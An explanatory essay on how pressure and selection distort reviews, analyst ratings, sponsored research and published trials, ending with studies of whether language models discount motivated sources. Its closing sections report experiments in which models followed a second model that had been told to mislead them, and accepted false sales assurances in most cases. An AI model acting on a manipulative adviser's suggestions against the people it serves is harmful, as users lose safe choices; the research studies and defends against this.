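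Employers can also ask for favourable reviews. Fortune (2019) reported on a Wall Street Journal analysis that found unusual bursts of Glassdoor reviews at several large companies, most often in the month before the site calculated its annual rankings. Many of the companies said they encourage employee feedback. The timing suggests a campaign but can't show whether anyone wrote something they didn't believe. Glassdoor prohibits incentives and coercion, and may put an "Inflated Reviews" alert on an employer's page when it has evidence of manipulation. An assistant should look for that alert before counting any reviews.

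### Analysts who give two answers

With stock analysts, researchers can separate deliberate distortion from sincere optimism. Some analysts work for a bank that has helped the company they rate sell its shares. These affiliated analysts give more positive recommendations than others do, but that alone doesn't show they are insincere. The bank may have taken the company on as a client because its analysts already admired it.

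*Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) compares each analyst's stock recommendation with the same analyst's earnings forecast. Company managers like a "buy" recommendation, but shortly before announcing earnings they prefer a low forecast that the company can beat. An analyst who wants to please them should therefore recommend the shares warmly but forecast cautiously, whereas a sincere optimist should be positive in both.

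In data on about 2,500 companies from 1994 to 2002, affiliated analysts made more positive recommendations than other analysts but lower forecasts, and those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative forecasts. Unaffiliated analysts as a group showed no such pattern, but between 44% and 76% of them, depending on the measure, also showed strong signs of strategic distortion. The absence of a declared conflict therefore doesn't prove that an analyst is candid.

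The same conflict may lead analysts to tell favoured clients something different from their public advice. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, looked for cases where fund managers sold a share that an analyst they were connected to had publicly recommended. Managers were more likely to vote for such analysts in industry awards. The recommended shares that the voting managers bought later outperformed those they sold. The evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded the private conversations, but it is consistent with analysts publicly rating both strong and weaker companies a "buy".

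A reader loses less information when the inflation is uniform. If every affiliated analyst raised every rating by one grade, the reader could lower each rating by one. Large investors correct for inflated recommendations, according to Malmendier and Shanthikumar, but small investors don't. However, a company that already deserves the top grade can't be rated any higher. If the next-best company is also given the top grade, the reader can't tell the two apart by correcting the ratings and needs another statement, such as the earnings forecast.

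### Fans, with and without payment for accuracy

Fans usually feel pressure from loyalty rather than money. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected weekly predictions from American football fans throughout the 2008 season. The fans stayed too optimistic about their favourite teams all season, even though the researchers rewarded accuracy and the fans saw every result. This suggests that they believed their predictions, since a fan who privately expected a defeat could have earned more by predicting one.

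Political supporters seem to be less sincere. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers made one party look good or bad. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. Paying people to admit they didn't know as well cut it by about 80%. Much of the original gap therefore came from people supporting their party instead of saying what they believed, and some of them had picked the flattering answer without knowing the right one.

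Statements by political supporters therefore deserve a larger discount when the supporters are not paid for accuracy. Payment did not remove the football fans' bias, so a reader would do better to compare their past predictions with the results. Neither study measured fans' reviews of products or films, where nobody pays for accuracy and there may be no result to check a review against.

### Reviews for money

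Payment does not always make reviews more favourable. In an experiment in *Reducing Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, some participants had to review their employer to be paid, while others were paid even if they declined. The voluntary reviews were more negative and less moderate than the required ones, according to Chicago Booth's *Love It or Hate It?*. Offering a fairly large reward for a review, whatever it said, reduced this negative bias. Such a reward can affect who writes without favouring either verdict, so payment alone isn't a reason to discount a review.

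Sellers who buy fake reviews pay only for positive ones. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruited people to buy their products on Amazon. The seller refunded the price once the buyer had posted a five-star review, and added a commission, averaging $6.24, for about 15% of products. Amazon marked these reviews as verified purchases, though many reviewers had not opened the product.

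The researchers followed about 1,500 products. After the recruiting began, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. The number of reviews per week roughly doubled. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the products' reviews, after more than 100 days on average.

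When ratings are already close to five, it takes many fake reviews to raise the average by 0.2 stars. If ordinary buyers went on giving 4.3 stars on average, two in every seven reviews would have to be five-star fakes to lift the average to 4.5. The two-state model's formula for a single review applies here if *p* is the share of reviews that are fake and favourable. With the same *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, an honest review has a ratio of 2.7. The ratio falls to 1.7 if two reviews in seven are fake, but only to 2.2 if one in ten is. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites one in ten as the UK government's minimum estimate for third-party shopping sites. But fake reviews cluster on the products whose sellers buy them, so a site-wide average is a poor guide to any one page.

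The formula also assumes that good and bad products have the same share of fake reviews. In some economic models, sellers of good products buy more fake reviews because they gain more from being noticed. He et al. found evidence for the opposite. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for newer products. The researchers conclude that fake reviews are bought mostly for low-quality products, although these products' ratings had not been especially low before the buying began.

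Where fake reviews are harder to observe, researchers have to infer them. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of 2,931 US hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with reviews on Expedia, where only customers could. They expected independent hotels with small owners to cheat more, because these hotels have more to gain and less to lose if caught. They estimated that such a hotel had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, when the average hotel had 120 reviews in total. A hotel next to one of these independents had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

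The result for a hotel's own reviews is the weaker of the two. The estimated effects shrank by about half when the researchers accounted for other hotel features, and the effect of being independent lost statistical significance when they also allowed for differences between the largest hotel brands. PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews* reports that TripAdvisor pointed to personalised service in response. Better service might explain extra praise for small hotels, but not extra complaints about the hotel next door. The result for those complaints held up much better, and it means that bad reviews can be fake too.

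Close reading may not reveal which reviews are fake. In tests by Meng and colleagues, people trying to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. The language models in the study did no better. Machines make fakes cheaper to produce, which could raise the share of fakes on sites that don't check for a purchase, although a machine-written fake is no more misleading than one written by a person.

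### Who paid for the research

The largest body of evidence concerns medical research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and on conclusions as low quality.

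Part of this seems to come from slanted conclusions. Conclusions in sponsored research matched the study's own results 0.83 times as often as in other research. A reader can partly correct for that by reading the results instead of the summary. But the results were also more favourable in sponsored studies, and standard checks of study quality didn't explain why. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. The four papers on harmful side effects were too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

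When most conclusions are already positive, even a ratio as modest as 1.34 can mean a large difference in how often studies are critical. In the cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites, 62% of the nonprofit-sponsored studies and 95% of the company-sponsored ones reached favourable or neutral conclusions. That is a ratio of only 1.5, but it means that 38% of the nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the company-sponsored ones.

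The average rise also doesn't determine how much to discount sponsored studies. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies favour 80% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. Independent studies would then favour 55% of drugs overall, and the average rise would bring sponsored studies to about 74%. Companies could reach 74% honestly if 87% of the drugs they tested worked, and a favourable conclusion would keep its likelihood ratio of 2.7. They could also reach it by testing the same mixture of drugs as everyone else but favouring 90% of those that work and 57% of those that don't, which would lower the ratio to 1.6.

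Lundh and colleagues conclude that an industry bias exists, but their averages can't show how it is divided between good drugs and bad ones. The size of the bias also varies by field. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, cite a 2007 analysis in which nutrition studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to be favourable. In their own field, natural language processing, they found an industry-affiliated author on 27.65% of papers, and on more than a third in 2024. They did not measure whether these conflicts of interest changed the findings.

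The effects below are in different units, so a larger number doesn't necessarily call for a larger discount.

| Group | Pressure | Measured effect | How directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment workers | Fear of retaliation | Deniability raised harassment reports by 45% to 290% | Very directly: Boudreau and colleagues assigned survey methods at random |
| US employees | NDAs | Ratings fell about 5–6% after laws narrowed NDAs | Fairly directly: Sockin and colleagues used changes in the law, but the mix of reviewers also changed |
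| Affiliated stock analysts | Pleasing company managers and winning business | More positive recommendations but lower forecasts | Indirectly: Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared two statements by the same analyst |
| Football fans | Team loyalty | Optimism lasted all season | Fairly directly: Massey and colleagues compared predictions with results |
| Political supporters | Party loyalty | Payment for accuracy cut the gap between parties by more than half | Very directly: Bullock and colleagues varied the payment in an experiment |
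| Buyers recruited on Facebook | Refund for a five-star review | Products' average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars for a few weeks | Partly: He and colleagues observed the recruiting, but only compared ratings before and after |
| Independent hotels with small owners | Profit | About seven more fake positive reviews than large-owner chain hotels, where the average hotel has 120 reviews | Indirectly: Mayzlin and colleagues compared two sites |
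| Sponsored drug and device studies | Funding by the manufacturer | Favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often | Indirectly: Cochrane compared studies that may have tested different treatments |

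## Why does online text look more unanimous than people's experience?

Most of the pressures above change what people write, but pressure can also change who writes. When states narrowed NDAs, employer ratings fell partly because some people began posting for the first time. Even a page of candid reviews can mislead if people with other experiences are missing.

Before an assistant can read about an experience, somebody has to buy the product or take the job, and then feel like writing about it. A site has to publish the review and leave it up. Then a search engine has to return the page, or a developer has to include it in a training set. At any of these stages, favourable experiences can be more likely to get through than unfavourable ones.

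### How selection multiplies

Suppose satisfied customers post a review 20% of the time and dissatisfied customers 2% of the time (both rates are invented). If a blender satisfies 600 of its 1,000 buyers, they write 120 favourable reviews and the other 400 buyers write 8 complaints, so 94% of the reviews are favourable. If a worse blender satisfies only 300 of its 1,000 buyers, it gets 60 favourable reviews and 14 complaints, so 81% of its reviews are still favourable.

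A favourable review therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.81, or about 1.16, and ten of them favour the better blender by about 4 to 1. If the reviews came from a random sample of buyers, each would have a ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and ten would favour the better blender by 1,024 to 1. The reviewers are honest and independent in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who posts.

Selection also makes complaints more informative. Complaints make up 6% of the better blender's reviews and 19% of the worse one's, so a review is about three times as likely to be a complaint if the blender is the worse one. In a random sample, it would be 1.75 times as likely. It takes nearly eight favourable reviews to offset one complaint on the review page, whereas one would be more than enough in a random sample.

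The calculation is simpler in odds. Satisfied buyers are ten times as likely to post, so the better blender's odds of 1.5 to 1 among buyers become 15 to 1 on the page. Each later stage multiplies the odds again:

$$\text{odds on the page} = \text{odds among buyers} \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots$$

Each *s* is the chance that a favourable experience gets through a stage, divided by the chance that an unfavourable one does. If the seller deletes half of all complaints, that stage has an *s* of 2. The two pages become 97% and 90% favourable, and ten favourable reviews now shift the odds towards the better blender by only about 2 to 1. If the seller deletes every complaint, both pages are 100% favourable, and the praise on them doesn't help a reader tell which blender is better.

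Small biases compound quickly. If four successive stages each passed on praise at twice the rate of criticism, an evenly divided public would produce a page that is 94% favourable.

### Who bothers to write

On Amazon in 2005, between 72% and 78% of ratings for books, DVDs and videos had four or five stars. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, call the pattern J-shaped because many ratings have five stars, some have one and few fall in between. To see what people would say if everyone answered, they had every member of a group review the same music CD. The ratings had a single peak and averaged well below the CD's ratings on Amazon. Only 3% of participants gave it five stars and 7% gave it one.

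Hu and colleagues blame two kinds of self-selection. People who expect to dislike a product don't buy it, and buyers with moderate opinions seldom write reviews. Participants in the CD experiment hadn't chosen the CD and all had to rate it. This removed both kinds of selection at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The distinction matters because a reader who already likes that kind of music resembles the buyers and loses little from the absence of reviews by people who dislike it.

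The J shape is common well beyond Amazon. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl assembled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms for *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (2018). Many were extreme and most were positive, according to Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive*.

Employer reviews are different. *Reducing Bias in Online Employer Reviews* reports an experiment in which voluntary reviews were more negative than required ones. Glassdoor's "give to get" policy asks visitors to contribute a review in return for access to other people's. Chamberlain (2017), in *Give to Get*, examined more than 116,000 Glassdoor reviews and found that the policy makes ratings less polarised. Glassdoor published this study of its own policy and had an interest in the result, but the experiment points the same way.

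If unhappy employees are more likely to post reviews, *s* is below 1 at this stage, and voluntary posting should produce more complaints than a survey would. That makes forty favourable reviews and no complaints harder to explain innocently.

### People who have promised not to write

Even after employees leave and no longer have a manager to fear, some still can't criticise the company because they have signed non-disparagement agreements.

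In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, bound departing staff to such an agreement for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement prohibited them from even acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

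Keeping the ban secret damaged the evidence as much as the ban itself did. If outsiders had known about the ban, they could have disregarded former OpenAI employees' silence. Instead, they saw that several senior people had just resigned and that no former employees were talking, and they had to guess why.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out.

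OpenAI soon changed course, telling former staff on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the agreements. According to Quartz, OpenAI also told CNBC that it would drop the clause from its standard departure paperwork. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, so some former staff may still be bound.

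### Reviews that sellers hold back

Sellers who run their own review pages can also choose what to publish. In November 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the clothing retailer Shein, partly over its handling of reviews. The FTC alleged that Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews that contained certain helpful words, but sent lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening, which delayed or blocked them (Richards, 2026, *Did you order from Shein?*). It also alleged that Shein suppressed reviews from shoppers who had returned items, who are presumably among the least satisfied.

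Even if negative reviews are only delayed, a new product's page looks better than it should during the weeks when most people are deciding whether to buy.

Shein agreed to pay $100 million and to stop suppressing negative reviews. A federal judge must still sign the order, and Shein neither admits nor denies the allegations (Hooke, 2026, *Shopped at Shein?*). Shein told the Associated Press that it disagrees with aspects of the FTC's account (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The payment covers all of the allegations, so its size doesn't show how many reviews Shein blocked.

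Since October 2024, a federal rule on consumer reviews has let the FTC seek civil penalties for this kind of filtering, currently up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a form letter for companies it suspects of breaking the rule, reprints the text. A business may not imply that its site shows most or all of the reviews it received if it is withholding some because they are negative. It may reject reviews that are obscene, defamatory or off-topic, or that it reasonably believes are fake, as long as it applies the same standards to positive and negative reviews. The rule also bans using groundless legal threats or intimidation to get a review removed.

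The rule leaves much of the selection in place. It forbids giving a false impression of the reviews but doesn't forbid filtering them, so a company can still print a page of flattering quotations if it doesn't present them as most or all of its reviews. The rule also doesn't address customers who never write reviews. And it probably doesn't cover employees who rate their employer, because it defines a consumer review as a consumer's evaluation.

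The FTC was acting against review suppression before the rule. It required another clothing retailer, Fashion Nova, to pay $4.2 million over claims that it blocked negative reviews, and in January 2025 the agency announced nearly $2.4 million in refunds to customers. Enforcement of the rule increased in 2026, and the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) welcomed an "age of enforcement". Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a complaint against Premium Home Service and a settlement with TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller. Penalties may deter some sellers, but an assistant looking at a page without complaints still can't tell whether the seller removed any.

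### Studies that nobody publishes

Nobody outside the company can see what is missing from most review pages. Drug trials are an exception, because companies that want to sell a drug in the US must submit their trials, including the disappointing ones, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the trials published in medical journals.

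The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and 37 of those were published. The other 36 trials were negative or questionable. Companies and researchers left 22 of them unpublished, published 11 in a way that conveyed a positive result, and reported only 3 as not positive. A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared to show that the drug worked.

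These figures let us separate the effect of selection from that of slanted writing. If the 11 trials had been written up faithfully, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, would have been positive. Leaving out 22 trials therefore raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and slanted writing raised it to 94%. Readers cannot recover the missing trials by reading the published ones more carefully. In terms of the model, a positive trial was 2.5 times as likely to be published as any other.

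### What reaches a training set

Developers who build training sets from the web usually remove duplicates, spam, offensive language and text that a filter rates as low quality. Researchers know little about how this changes the balance between praise and complaints. The obvious test would be to count all the favourable and unfavourable documents about a set of products in a web crawl, before and after each filter. No published study seems to have done this.

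Filtering training data could make the opinions in it look more unanimous or less. A filter for offensive words might remove angry complaints more often than polite praise, while a spam filter might remove a lot of advertising and fake reviews. In the nearest evidence, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021), researchers found that the banned-word list used to filter C4, a public training set, disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups. That is a reason to expect such filters to have side effects, but it doesn't show how they affect the mix of opinions about a blender or an employer.

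The effect of deletion is just as uncertain. Amazon was slow to delete reviews of products whose sellers bought fake ones, so a crawler that copied the pages in the meantime would have kept the fakes. It would also have kept an honest complaint that a company later got taken down. The reviews a model learns from may therefore depend on the date of the crawl.

An assistant that searches the web adds another round of selection. If a site shows its "most helpful" reviews first and the assistant reads only ten, the site's ranking adds another *s* to the formula, and outsiders seldom know the value of that *s*.

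### Updating on how the evidence was chosen

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but can leave facts out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. The buyer has learned that someone who wants to sell the box chose to mention a stamp, and would be mistaken to update as if they had come across the stamp themselves.

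The same truthful report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the reporter chose what to include. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report only those three flips, whatever the results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they had decided to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

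So the likelihood ratio to use is the probability of *being shown* this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of being shown it if the claim is false. Some false claims are hard to argue for using only true statements, so a hired arguer's good case is still evidence to the extent that it would have been harder to make if the claim were false.

### When silence is evidence

In the coin example, the reader learns about seven flips that nobody mentioned. Missing reviews can be informative in the same way if the reader knows how many people could have written one.

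Take the two blenders again, and a page with ten favourable reviews and no complaints. A buyer of the better blender writes nothing 87.2% of the time, and a buyer of the worse one 92.6% of the time. If there have been 100 buyers, 90 of them were silent, and the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.12}{0.06}\right)^{10} \times \left(\frac{0.872}{0.926}\right)^{90} \approx 4.6$$

The same ten reviews favour the better blender by about 93 to 1 if there were only 50 buyers, but they favour the worse one by about 89 to 1 if there were 200, because the better blender should have collected about 24 favourable reviews from that many buyers. Real posting rates are much less certain than this example assumes, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, ten reviews from 50 buyers are clearly a better sign than ten from 200, and a reader who looks only at the reviews can't tell how many buyers there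 were.

Silence is weak evidence when people would have kept quiet anyway. Suppose each former employee of a company with a serious safety problem has a 10% chance of speaking out, compared with 1% at a company without one. If thirty former employees are free to talk, silence from all of them is about 17 times as likely at a company without a serious problem as at a company with one. If an agreement restricting what they can say reduces those chances to 0.5% and 0.1%, their silence is only 1.1 times as likely.

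To use this, outsiders need to know who is free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists former staff who might still be bound by non-disparagement agreements. Three people came off the list after reporting that they had never signed one, and a fourth after reporting a recent release. This helps readers judge whose silence to take seriously, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI's conduct. A former employee who is free to talk may still own shares that would lose value if they criticised the company.

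Companies can also withhold information. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) discusses sellers who reveal information selectively, such as a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model is cheaper to run. Milgrom helped develop the theory of such disclosures in 1981, and its best-known result is that buyers can infer unfavorable information from a seller's silence.

Suppose every employer surveys its staff and gets a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally common. Employers can hide their score but can't fake it. If nobody published, job seekers would assume that each employer had the average score of 50, so employers above 50 would gain by publishing. The average among those still silent would then drop to 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and this would continue until only the lowest scorers had nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked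 perfectly, job seekers could assume that any missing score was terrible.

Unravelling stops working when the reader isn't sure that the seller has anything to reveal. If half of all employers never ran a survey, and they are no better or worse than the rest, unravelling stops at a score of about 41. Employers who scored below that keep quiet and look the same as employers without a survey. A job seeker should estimate every silent employer at 41, which is too low for most of those with no survey and too high for those hiding a bad one.

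It therefore helps to ask employers for a figure they are all sure to have, such as the number of people who left last year. An employer who won't give that figure can't plausibly claim not to know it.

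## Do language models take a single source's incentives into account?

It is worth checking whether language models discount one review by a frightened employee before asking whether they discount forty. Discounting such a review takes what psychologists call vigilance, which means adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's competence and motives. Most experiments on vigilance in language models involve a single speaker, such as a friend who earns a referral bonus, a sponsored YouTuber or a salesperson.

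### How much to trust advice from someone with a stake

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how an ideal listener would treat such advice. They assume that a speaker weighs the listener's benefit against their own:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S$$

Here $R_L$ is what the listener gains by following the advice and $R_S$ is what the speaker gains. Benevolence, $\lambda$, runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker usually gives the advice with the highest joint reward, expecting the listener to take it at face value. A vigilant listener reasons backwards from the advice, using the speaker's motives to work out the likelihood ratio, which is how likely this speaker was to give the advice if it were good relative to how likely if it were bad.

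Suppose someone recommends one of two credit cards, only one of which suits you, and you have no idea which. The table shows how confident you should be that the recommended card is the one that suits you. The figures assume that the odds of the speaker recommending one card over the other are $e^{4d}$, where $d$ is the difference in joint reward. They also assume that the bonus is worth as much to the speaker as the right card is to you.

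| Speaker | No bonus | Bonus for this card | Bonus for whichever card suits you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.1) | 60% | 51% | 98% |
| Friend (λ = 0.5) | 88% | 66% | 98% |
| Partner (λ = 0.9) | 97% | 96% | 98% |

The stranger with a bonus recommends the card 98% of the time if it suits you and 96% of the time if it doesn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.02, about the same as for a frightened employee's review in the earlier example. The same equation covers an employee if $R_S$ includes the penalty for angering a manager. A bonus that depends on your getting the right card makes even a stranger's advice reliable (last column), so "distrust anyone who is paid" is a poor rule.

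People's judgments follow this pattern closely. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 people judged recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit-card version, the speaker was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. The average judgments for each of the 16 combinations correlated with the rational model's predictions at .94 to .99, although the researchers had fitted three of the model's parameters to the answers. People also trusted advice more when an incentive benefited both sides.

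### Stated bonuses and real advertisements

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave the same kind of vignette to language models. Each language model rated the product, how much the speaker cared about the listener, and how attractive the bonus was. The researchers put the ratings of the speaker's care and the bonus into the rational model and checked whether it predicted the product rating. A high correlation between the predicted and actual product ratings means that the language model's rating of the product follows from its own view of the speaker.

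The leading non-reasoning models of the time did well, with correlations of 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three small models scored between 0.29 and 0.61. Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse than the leading group, with o1 and o3-mini scoring about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the advice itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it, which is the position an assistant is usually in.

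More reasoning didn't help in a simpler test either. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue than yellow circles a noisy image contained, then saw another player's number. Both moved their estimates less towards a number offered as advice than towards one they had "spied", as people do. They also moved less when the two players were competing. But when Wu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models moved further towards the other player's number in every condition, and in three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way, compared with about a third for people.

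The researchers then tested three of the models on real advertisements, asking for the same ratings of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos with the brand names removed. Across four ways of asking, the correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31, a statistically significant gain in 8 of 12 cases. Even with that sentence, the correlation was higher for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest in 10 of 12 comparisons, and it was zero for both in the other two.

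The drop probably exaggerates the difference between vignettes and real life. In the vignettes, the bonus ranged from nothing to $1,000, and the model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, so the contrast between them was hard to miss. Every YouTuber had a sponsor, and the model saw each one separately. When speakers' motives vary less, correlations tend to be lower even for a careful reader. Wu and colleagues also point out that the models may have used signs of competence, which the rational model leaves out. They compared the models' ratings of the advertisements only with the rational model's, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

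The high correlations in the vignettes have a weakness too, because correlation shows whether ratings rise and fall together, but not by how much. A language model that rated the card 6.9 out of 7 without a bonus and 6.5 with a $1,000 bonus could correlate perfectly with an ideal listener whose ratings fell from 6 to 2. Someone deciding how far to discount an employee's review needs to know the size of the drop.

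### Motives that nobody mentions

The vignettes state the bonus in dollars, but employees rarely mention in a review that they fear a manager, so the assistant has to think of that motive without being told.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) studies the motives that language models attribute to people. In its main scenario, a doctor finds out that a colleague has been charging an insurer for treatment that never took place, and either says nothing or reports the fraud. Human participants rated how far the doctor acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or malice toward the colleague. When the doctor reported the fraud, four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, all gave lower ratings than people did for self-interest and malice, and higher ratings for concern for others. On a six-point scale, the gap ranged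 from about 0.1 points to as much as 1.5 for self-interest and 1.7 for malice.

The gap was easier to see when respondents answered in their own words. In a similar scenario at an insurance company, people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, while Google's Gemma 4 12B did so in at most 1%. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned this motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. Gemma could therefore use a motive stated in the text, but it seldom came up with one on its own.

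Wu and Shi also trained simple classifiers to detect each motive from Gemma's internal activations. The signal for self-interest and malice was weak there too, so Gemma doesn't seem to have detected these motives internally and then left them out of its answer.

The human raters may have been too cynical, so their ratings aren't necessarily the truth. A whistleblower is also a poor stand-in for an employee praising the boss, since whistleblowers usually take a risk by speaking and the employee avoids one. Still, the results suggest that an assistant may overlook an incentive unless the page or the user mentions it.

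### Advisers with a hidden aim

Advice can also mislead newer models when they act on it instead of rating it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave three kinds of task to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In four tasks, the model had to find a safe download of a video game among websites that carried real viruses. In ten, it had to pick the best of four online listings, one of which was a scam. In another ten, it had to choose which of four proposed code changes fixed a security flaw.

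A second model, GPT-5, gave advice at each step. It had the right answer, and the researchers had told it either to help or to mislead. The models being tested were told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Misleading advice lowered this by 40.6 percentage points on average, from 27.8 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 48.3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Being good at a task gave little protection against misleading advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the websites but only 10 on the code. Helpful advice raised average success by 19.9 points, to 91.1%.

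Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the value of each suggested action from −1 to 1. Misleading suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54, so the models could usually recognize bad advice. The researchers conclude that the models trusted the adviser naively. That is plausible, but averages don't show whether a model followed suggestions it had rated as harmful or mostly those it had misjudged.

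The simpler of the two remedies tested was a warning that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative. It recovered 18.1 points under misleading advice, but only 0.8 on the code tasks.

The other remedy was a "vigilance harness", a program that keeps the adviser's arguments out of the decision. One query extracts the action the adviser wants. Another, which omits the advice, estimates that action's value, *v*. A third picks an action as if there were no adviser. The program uses *v* to update a trust score for the adviser and follows the advice only if that score exceeds the model's estimated success rate without advice. The harness recovered 36.4 points.

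However, the harness also removed 17.2 of the 19.9 points that helpful advice had added. Agents using it scored about 4 points below their unaided performance with a misleading adviser and about 3 points above it with a helpful one, so the advice had little effect either way.

If trust starts at 0.5, a single suggestion with a positive value *v* raises it to $0.5 + v^2/4$ under the paper's settings. If a model succeeds 70% of the time alone, trust exceeds that rate only when *v* is above about 0.9, but the average helpful suggestion scored 0.54. The listings and code tasks involve only one decision, so a helpful adviser had no chance to build up trust.

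These experiments test whether a model can judge the content of advice when it knows nothing about the adviser's motive. With employee reviews, by contrast, the assistant can easily work out the motive but often has no way to check the content.

### A salesperson's assurance

*Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) studies salespeople, whose incentive comes from their job. Its 100 tasks come from CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark built on synthetic business records. In each task, a model reads the transcript of a sales call and decides whether the deal is sound or fails on budget, authority, need or timeline. The salesperson promised a feasible timeline in all 100 calls and said the order fitted the customer's budget in 76.

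These assurances provided no evidence for what they claimed. Twelve of the timelines were not feasible, but the salesperson made the same promise for those as for the rest, so the promise had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The salesperson said that the order fitted the budget in 57 of the 77 calls where it did and 19 of the 23 where it didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9.

The assurance was false in 31 cases. Seven models from four companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted the deal in 87% to 97% of those cases. Larger models and reasoning models did no better.

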